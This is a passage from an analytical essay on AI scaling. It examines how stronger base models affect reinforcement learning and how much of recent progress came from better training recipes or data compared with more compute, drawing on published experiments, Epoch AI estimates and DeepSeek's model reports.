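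The drop in pass@256 also matters less than it may seem, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. Training used 8 attempts per problem, which gave the model few chances to learn from its rarest successes. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than 1 percent of those groups of 8 would have included a correct answer. Training with 32 attempts per problem improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model as k increased.

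Longer training may give a different result. Khatri and colleagues summarise ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates on a mix of reasoning tasks. The model learned solution strategies that its base lacked, and it rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. Other researchers have reported new abilities after reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

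### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning using problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as right only if the reasoning steps were right too.

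On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent, and the benefit extended to test problems with 15 to 20 operations. Starting with problems far beyond the pretraining range didn't produce this gain.

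The group formula explains most of this. On familiar problems, the model already had a right answer among its 128 attempts, so pass@128 could not rise. On problems that were much too hard, it almost never succeeded, so almost none of its groups were useful. On problems between these extremes, it succeeded often enough to learn and still had room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the pretraining data while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. They used two story settings with the same underlying arithmetic, and included only very simple examples of the second. When these examples made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, the model's skills did not transfer to the second setting after reinforcement learning. At 1 percent they did, even on problems with 20 operations. The exact threshold is specific to this small artificial setup, but a base model that has seen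 a little of almost everything would let reinforcement learning extend the model's skills to more settings.

If better pretraining raises success rates in general, it should move the edge of a model's ability towards harder problems. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by varying model size or pretraining length, but other studies have. A "stronger" base model can be larger, trained for longer or trained on more reasoning data, and most studies vary only one of these cleanly.

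### Larger base models

The widest comparison of sizes is by Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied the same reinforcement learning, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, to seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models share an architecture, which removes one common source of confusion. For each size, the share of test problems that the model failed fell as a power of the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The power itself grew with size:

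k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters. For the base models, fitting the curve to models with up to 32 billion parameters gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. These constants predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's learning curve well, and the last column below uses them.

| Parameters | Score after reinforcement learning | Errors removed by ten times more reinforcement learning |
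|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 20% |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 25% |

Larger models therefore finished with higher scores and also improved more from the same increase in reinforcement learning. This is fairly direct evidence that the two kinds of training reinforce each other. But the benefit of size levels off, because the power in this formula cannot exceed 0.152, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning removes at most about 30 percent of errors. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, with different constants.

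Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but did little for coding or science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Khatri and colleagues studied whether larger models also have a higher ceiling. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In the longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters received 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and its fitted ceiling was about 65 percent. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement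 learning compute.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Scout also has a different architecture and Meta may have pretrained it on better data. The ceiling also depends on more than the base model. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 percent just by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision.

Ceilings are also hard to measure. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most training runs with limited compute end long before the curve levels off, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as a curve with a ceiling. Predictions from either fit were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. A larger base model that seems to have a higher ceiling may therefore just be learning faster over the range of compute tested.

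### Longer pretraining before the same reinforcement learning

In the study closest to this question, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues varied both model size and the length of pretraining, then applied the same post-training to every model. They used chess to make this affordable. Their models, which had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict the next token in records of human games, then to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, the models practised on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right.

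For the main comparison, they took models of four sizes at 8 to 11 points in their pretraining and gave each between 1,000 and 5,000 updates of reinforcement learning. They summarised the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at C_ref, a fixed reference level of C_RL, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

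Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning compared to 0.99 at the largest. (At 1, ranking the models from lowest to highest loss would also rank them from highest to lowest score.) Some runs stopped before the largest amount, and their scores there are extrapolated from a fitted line, so the 0.99 is a little less reliable than it looks. Models that had trained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of the token count and the rate of improvement. With the token count held fixed, larger models improved only slightly faster.

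In the chess study, pretraining loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores just before reinforcement learning. Most people judged GPT-4.5 by how it performed without reasoning training. If the chess result carries over to large language models, those early scores could have understated the benefit of the extra pretraining.

The chess setup has only 81 kinds of token, its answers are easy to check, and reasoning about it takes no general knowledge, so Shen and colleagues also ran a smaller test in mathematics. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, took 14 versions from different points in the run, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with longer pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. Because all the versions were the same size and nearly all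 their data came from one fixed mixture, this is the cleanest public evidence that longer pretraining makes reinforcement learning on a language model more effective.

The chess experiments also give an estimate of how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With little compute, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for the 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for the 680-million-parameter one. If total compute grew tenfold while that share rose from 20 to 28 percent, pretraining would still get nine times as much compute as before.

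By that standard, reasoning models of early 2025 used very little reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which skipped the usual fine-tuning stage, used reinforcement learning compute equal to 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. The chess models are a poor guide to the exact share at that scale, but the gap is consistent with Epoch AI's argument that additional money was then better spent on post-training.

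Shen and colleagues also tested pass@16. For all but the smallest model, reinforcement learning barely changed it and sometimes lowered it, while more pretraining often raised it. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' main result. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent to one of the chess model's top three choices. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, which partly cancelled out the gain.

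### Base models with more reasoning data

A model can also become easier to train without getting larger. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 base models, both with about 3 billion parameters. The Qwen model improved on a wide range of mathematics tests. The Llama model gained little and got worse on one test. It tended to give its final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the output length limit.

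Wang and colleagues suspected that the difference came from pretraining data, and tested this by giving the Llama model extra mid-training before reinforcement learning. In one comparison, they used 20 billion tokens from each of several collections of mathematical web pages. Two higher-quality collections led to large gains after reinforcement learning, while a third, FineMath-4plus, led to very small ones. The models had differed only slightly before reinforcement learning. Token count and model size were the same, so the data must explain the difference in gains.

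They then gave Llama models 200 billion tokens of mid-training on their best mixture and another 20 billion on worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. This larger experiment changed both how long the models trained and what data they trained on. Adding long worked solutions also made reinforcement learning less stable, with sudden jumps in answer length and drops in performance.

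Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they held total compute fixed. On their hardest problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8 percent better than reinforcement learning alone. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that data matters for much larger models too. After the same reinforcement learning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 50 percent on their test, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about 59 percent.

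So when reinforcement learning works better on a new base, the cause could be better data or mid-training and not a larger run.

### What a larger model costs to train this way

The compute needed to generate text during reinforcement learning probably helped keep OpenAI on smaller models in 2025. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, each update uses 768 attempts of up to about 14,000 tokens, or as many as 11 million tokens in total. A model with five times the active parameters needs five times the arithmetic to generate the same number of tokens.

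Generating attempts takes a larger share of the chips than of the arithmetic. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, yet Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generating attempts and 16 for updating the model. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, which makes it hard to use the chips fully.

The group formula roughly shows when a larger base is worth this price. Suppose the larger model costs five times as much per attempt and raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1 to 2 percent. The same money then buys about 3.5 times as many useful groups from the larger model. On an easier problem, where the rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, the smaller model provides four times as many, because most of its groups were already useful. This is a simplification, since some useful groups improve a model more than others, but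 it suggests that larger bases are worth the extra cost mainly on problems that smaller ones almost never solve.

Tan and colleagues saw a version of this trade-off when they gave their models equal reinforcement learning compute. The 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion one because it could go through more updates. Neither their comparison nor Khatri and colleagues' comparison with Scout includes the cost of pretraining the base models. The results show that a larger model, once pretrained, makes better use of reinforcement learning, but they don't show that pretraining one is worth the cost.

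Distillation further reduces the need for a large model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. It solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which reinforcement learning had not achieved. A small model can therefore get much of the benefit of a large one, but someone still has to train the large model. DeepSeek built R1 from a large base model, so anyone who trains on R1's solutions benefits from that pretraining without paying for it.

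### From small experiments to frontier models

The experiments are good evidence that better pretraining helps reinforcement learning in small and medium-sized models. Those on model size went up to 72 billion parameters, but those on length of pretraining used models with at most 1 billion. By the 6ND rule, the longest mathematics run took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for GPT-4. Public research has come closer to the frontier in reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and on newer chips. But the leading labs have since gone further, and according to the same paper, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

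For frontier models, the claim that a stronger base makes reinforcement learning work better rests mostly on remarks like Greg Brockman's about building on GPT-5.5's base, and on gossip about Google's base models that Nathan Lambert passed on. Neither gave results from applying the same reinforcement learning to an old base model and a new one. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues listed scaling laws covering both pretraining and reinforcement learning as future work, and the chess study still answers the question only at small scale.

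The effect could plausibly be weaker at a leading lab, which can first fine-tune a new base model on solutions from its best existing reasoning model. This raises the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, and it would help a weak base most, since a strong one may already have enough useful groups. Shen and colleagues did fine-tune every chess model before reinforcement learning, and the better-pretrained ones kept their lead. But the example lines of play came from the team's own pretrained models. Nobody has publicly tested whether the lead would survive fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger reasoning model.

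## Better recipes or more compute as the source of the gains

A lab can get a stronger base model by training it with more compute, or by using the same compute with a better recipe, meaning a better choice of data, network design and training method. Reinforcement learning should benefit either way, but the two routes have different limits. More compute requires chips, power and money, while a better recipe requires mostly research, and rivals can often copy it.

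### One loss and two possible causes

Researchers express the value of a recipe as a compute-efficiency multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it by comparing how much compute two recipes need to reach the same performance. If the new recipe needs a third as much as the old one, its multiplier is 3. A run's "effective compute" is its actual compute times its recipe's multiplier, which is the amount the old recipe would have needed to get the same result.

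In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss depends only on this product:

L = E + R × (f × C/C₀)^−0.178

R is the reducible loss that the old recipe reaches with compute C₀. Starting from Chinchilla, where R is 0.157, a lab can get the same improvement in several ways:

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Effective compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 |
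| Larger run, old recipe | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.921 |
| Same compute, better recipe | 5.9 × 10^23 | 10 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.921 |
| Some of each | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.921 |

An outsider who sees only the losses 1.974 and 1.921 can't tell which of the last three runs the lab did. They could tell if they also knew the compute of both runs and the old recipe's scaling law, or the loss of a third model trained with the new recipe and the old amount of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic published neither the compute figures nor results for such a third model with their loss curves.

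If a lab both improved its recipe and used more compute, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, because the two factors multiply. For example, twice the compute and a recipe five times as efficient increase effective compute tenfold, and the recipe accounts for log 5/log 10, or about 70 percent, of the growth.

### Seven years of models and datasets

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published the most direct public test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model design, including its training method, and one public dataset. They trained small models on combinations of the two, so a 2019 design could be paired with 2025 data, or a 2025 design with 2019 data.

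The designs run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Between the two, researchers improved the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), how a model represents word order, and the scaling of signals inside the network. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from a scrape of the whole web that a trained classifier rated as likely to improve a model.

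Patel and Han used five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They compared the finished models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because loss on one fixed text would favour whichever dataset most resembled that text. The multiplier for a newer dataset or design was the compute the 2019 version needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the newer one needed.

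At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12, and six years of better model designs gave a multiplier of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The combined gain is smaller than the separate gains imply. Patel and Han found that adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and they concluded that the two hardly interact. If so, gains of 12 times from data and 3.7 times from model design should multiply to 44 times. But when they changed both together, efficiency rose by only 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years. Perhaps the two kinds of gain overlap more than they concluded, or perhaps the multiplier depends heavily on the score at which it is measured. Data still improved efficiency more than model design did, but the exact ratio is less certain.

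The choice of test also affects which dataset looks better. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. OLMES questions are in ordinary English prose, and much of what a model learns from patents or code doesn't help answer them. A coding test might have reversed the result.

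Patel and Han's largest runs used about one two-millionth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, and they give two reasons why their result may not hold for much larger models. The first is that model research mainly made larger runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and each step can become too slow. Mixture-of-experts designs, stability fixes and faster attention software reduced these problems. Patel and Han compare the effect of this research to a container ship, which is no faster than a sailboat but can carry far more.

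*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of very long texts, which the original transformer could read in principle but which took too much memory in practice. A 2019 change fixed the problem but reduced quality somewhat, and later changes recovered most of the loss. In a small test on short texts, the 2019 change would have had a multiplier below one, even though it helped make today's long-context models possible.

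Their second caveat concerns data. Poor text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model may have room for both. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a lab with a huge budget would have to train on it dozens of times, which usually works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. The 12-fold gain from data could therefore be smaller at the frontier, while the 3.7-fold gain from model design could be larger.

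The experiment also left out synthetic data, text written by experts and most other new sources. Most of the datasets come from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and a lab can only get so much better at selecting text from a fixed stock.

Beren Millidge had argued a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that most algorithmic progress came from better data, but also saw signs that real changes to models were starting to matter more, such as the growing use of Muon, a new optimiser. DeepSeek has since trained most of the parameters of its V4 models with Muon, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

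### Epoch AI's split between compute and software

Epoch AI approached the question from the other end, using benchmark scores of finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

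capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software, which covers data and algorithms. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in recipe, so the estimate uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

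Fixing k gives a value of b for every model with a compute estimate. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a lab would need to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so software accounts for a little over half of the progress and compute for the rest.

This estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama generation k is taken from, the yearly multiplier could be anywhere from 1 to 50, and software could contribute 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Compute's share of the progress could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 82 percent.

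"Software" here also includes reasoning training. Every model that raised the top score after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so part of the sixfold yearly gain did not come from pretraining.

GPT-4.5 is a cleaner case because it had no such training. It scored 2.09 on this scale, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4. If it used ten times the compute, that alone should have added 0.39 of the 0.49-unit gain. The remaining 0.10 corresponds to a recipe less than twice as efficient as GPT-4's, after almost two years. By this estimate, scale produced most of GPT-4.5's improvement, and OpenAI's pretraining recipe had improved far more slowly than the industry's software overall.

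*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI (February 2026), reviews estimates of how much more efficient training recipes become each year. For pretraining, published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. Ho's own guess, which also counts post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One reason Ho gives to doubt this guess is that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to fit it. The models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer recipe about a million times more efficient.

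Better data is one possible explanation for the gap. Ho mentions an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Training both models took about 103 percent of the teacher's compute, so the efficiency multiplier is over 30 only if the teacher's training is left out. A lab that reports only its final run can make its recipe look much more efficient than it is.

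The other explanation is that some recipes become more efficient as the runs get larger.

### Recipes that work better at scale

A single multiplier assumes that a new recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every size. This holds if the old and new scaling curves fall at the same rate. Suppose instead that the reducible loss falls as C^−p under the old recipe and as C^−q under the new one, with q larger than p. The multiplier then grows with compute:

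f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − p/q)

For example, with p = 0.15 and q = 0.18, a hundredfold increase in C roughly doubles the multiplier. A lab could therefore improve its efficiency relative to the old recipe just by scaling up, without inventing anything.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced after 2017. To match a small transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. Later refinements, such as better normalisation and position encoding, gave about the same compute saving at every size the researchers tested.

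They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and combined them with other estimates:

| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's split of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. For runs as small as 10^16 FLOP, the decade of progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain.

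This surprising result rests on extrapolating the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude, from models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. Their total is a factor of 6.5 below an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the same period, and better data could account for part of the difference.

If they are right, there is no single way to divide the gain between compute and recipes, because most of it came from having both. With the compute of 2012, a transformer would have been only moderately better than an LSTM, and an LSTM would have wasted most of the compute available in 2023.

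*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading of the result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because labs were making their runs larger. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have looked for and found other methods. So the result doesn't prove that recipes would stop improving without more compute.

It also matters less for 2025 and 2026 than for earlier years, because every leading lab had adopted transformers and Chinchilla's correction long before then. Scale-dependent recipes can explain the recent gains only if labs found new ones. Public evidence that Gundlach and colleagues take from other papers suggests that mixture-of-experts models cut the compute needed by about half, regardless of scale.

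Better data may be a stronger candidate. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of a web dataset. Some versions had duplicates, offensive pages or badly formatted text removed. In others, a language model had rewritten the pages more clearly, as questions and answers, or in the style of a textbook.

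These changes altered every part of the fitted scaling law, including the exponents. A method that worked best in small runs could fall behind in larger ones, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by orders of magnitude across datasets. Ardalani and colleagues advise labs to compare whole scaling curves, because rankings from small experiments are often misleading. This strengthens Patel and Han's caveat about filtering. Their factor of 12 could shrink or grow at frontier scale, and their experiment is too small to show which.

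### When compute grows faster than text

Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3 percent. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked what a lab should do with unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text. They used only 200 million tokens so that they could recreate this situation without much compute.

The usual approach is to train a bigger model and go through the text several times. This helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

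Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the standard one. With this stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew.

They then added ensembling, which meant training several copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, and averaging their predictions. Together, three copies with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One likely reason is that each copy learns somewhat different patterns from the same text.

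To measure the benefit, they calculated how much more text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss:

| Method | Best models trained | Predicted limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is therefore an extrapolation to infinitely many copies of an infinitely large model. The best ensemble actually trained, five copies with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched a standard model trained on 3.75 times the data. That is still a large gain from fairly simple changes. Distilling eight copies into one model of the original size kept 83 percent of the benefit, so most of the gain is available without the compute needed to run several models.

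However, if each of the five copies went through the text 16 times, as their settings suggest, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as a 600-million-parameter model trained in the standard way. The recipe gives a lab a useful way to use extra compute after the text has run out, but it doesn't save compute. It therefore weakens Sutskever's argument that the internet's fixed supply of text must end the gains from pretraining.

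Nobody has publicly shown that the method works at the frontier. Kim and colleagues tested it on up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that its advantage continues beyond that, but leading labs train on tens of trillions. Those labs also tend to train fairly small models on a lot of text, so overfitting has been less of a problem for them. They would benefit most from the method once they wanted to train models too large for the text they had.

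Mixture-of-experts models may bring that moment closer. According to the slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), the amount of data these models need grows with their total parameters, not just the active ones, and repeating text more than about twice harms them more than it harms dense models.

Synthetic data is the other way around the shortage. Ardalani and colleagues found that a mixture of natural and rewritten text consistently beat either one alone, though the best mixture changed with scale. DeepSeek has been more wary. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes removing poor machine translations and the output of weaker models from the training data. DeepSeek's researchers regard such text as hidden duplication, because it mostly restates what the dataset already contains, and think it can do harm in a long training run. Both can be right if the model that writes the text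 is good enough and the lab doesn't use too much of it.

### What DeepSeek's published runs show

Companies that release their models' weights often also publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can estimate the training compute with the 6ND rule. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, used slightly less compute.

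| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The last row assumes that training uses all 16 billion active parameters. V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion of them to process a prompt, but it needs the rest to predict tokens. All five runs are small by the standards of the leading American labs. Even V4-Pro used only about a twentieth of the compute usually estimated for GPT-4.5.

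DeepSeek's two V4 models come close to the experiment the closed labs haven't published. They share nearly the same data and training method, but Pro used 3.9 times as much compute as the other, almost entirely because it is larger. DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, alongside the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3 of the same size with some further training.

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests with about a quarter less compute, so the recipe had clearly improved. V4-Pro then beat V4-Flash on 22 of the 24, which is good evidence that a larger run still pays when the recipe stays almost the same. Scores on five of the tests give a rough idea of how much each change contributed:

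| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Share of the gain from V3.2 to V4-Pro due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 74% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 45.0 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 52% |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 48% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 42% |

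The last column is based on the assumption that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 3.9 times the compute added 5.2 points between Flash and Pro. At that rate, the threefold increase from V3 to V4-Pro would account for 4.1 points, about half of the total gain of 8.0.

These shares are approximate, and other tests fit the pattern less well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, V4-Flash did worse than V3.2, so the extra compute accounts for more than all of V4-Pro's gain. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, even V4-Pro scored lower than V3.2. Base models can also fail a test because of its format, as Microsoft AI found with its own models. Still, the large effect on factual recall is what one would expect from a larger model.

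DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash a few months later. The company reports that its base model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with less than half the compute, and credits part of this to better data. V4.1-Flash scored 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, slightly above V4-Pro. It used only about 1.3 times as much compute as V3, and by the same method, the extra compute accounts for roughly an eighth of its gain over V3 on that test.

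But the smaller model still trailed on some tests. On MultiLoKo, which tests local knowledge in many languages, V4-Flash scored 42.6, V4.1-Flash 45.5 and V4-Pro 50.9, so the new recipe closed about a third of the gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro. DeepSeek also acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Better recipes seem to make up for smaller scale fairly quickly on common academic tests, but more slowly on tests that require recall of obscure facts.

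Compute explains roughly half to three quarters of DeepSeek V4-Pro's improvement on most of the tests in the table. It explains only a small part of the improvement in V4.1-Flash, from DeepSeek's cheaper line, on the one test where the comparison is easy, so looking at that line alone would suggest that scale hardly mattered.

### The share that belongs to scale

The closed labs' gains are harder to divide between recipes and compute, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation. Several models appear on both Ho and colleagues' scale and the public Epoch Capabilities Index, and one unit on the first corresponds to about 27 points on the second. Ten times the training compute should therefore add about 10 points to the index.

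OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. How much of this 24-point gain came from scale depends on how much training compute grew between the two models, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed:

| Growth in training compute | Points from compute | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 3 times | 5 | 21% |
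| 10 times | 10 | 43% |
| 17 times (fivefold a year) | 13 | 53% |

Different values of k from the Llama models would give results between 31 and 52 percent instead of 43 percent. The calculation also assumes that compute improves a reasoning model in 2026 as much as it improved a Llama model, which nobody has tested.

The most reasonable estimate seems to be that more compute produced between a fifth and a half of the gains in 2025 and 2026 together. A much higher share would require compute to have grown faster than its long-run trend. It would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's loss curve, because producing the 2026 drop through scale alone would have taken an implausibly large run. A share close to zero would be hard to reconcile with V4-Pro, where a larger model clearly did better with nearly the same recipe.

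Scale probably contributed little to the gains of 2025, apart from compute for reinforcement learning, and more to those of 2026, when several labs introduced new and apparently larger base models. In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely cause than recipes that depend on scale. OpenAI also built GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

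The split between recipes and compute is even less certain for pretraining alone. Epoch AI's index includes gains from post-training, while the loss curves exclude them but come without compute figures. Patel and Han's experiment separates data from model design but stops at 10^19 FLOP. DeepSeek's reports give both compute and base-model scores, but only for runs far below the frontier. Nobody knows whether a larger run still improves a model as much at 10^26 FLOP as it did at 10^25.

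The leading labs almost certainly have better answers, since they can compare the scaling curves of old and new recipes. Sebastian Borgeaud's team at Google does this to test its many small improvements. If OpenAI or Anthropic published a curve from 2024 and one from 2026, with the compute of the final runs marked on them, a measurement would replace most of these estimates.

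## Gigawatt clusters as evidence of what the labs expect

The labs keep the compute behind their models secret, but outsiders can study their data centres by counting cooling units in satellite images and reading building permits. Anthropic and SpaceX have also filed to sell shares to the public, and their filings describe their contracts. Data centre spending seems to be better evidence of what the labs expect than an executive praising scaling in an interview, because the companies are risking hundreds of billions of dollars. It is harder to tell whether they expect larger pretraining runs in particular to be worthwhile, because chips bought for pretraining can just as well run reinforcement learning, test new ideas or serve customers.

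### The largest sites and contracts

Analysts usually measure a site's size by its IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI. Most figures below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

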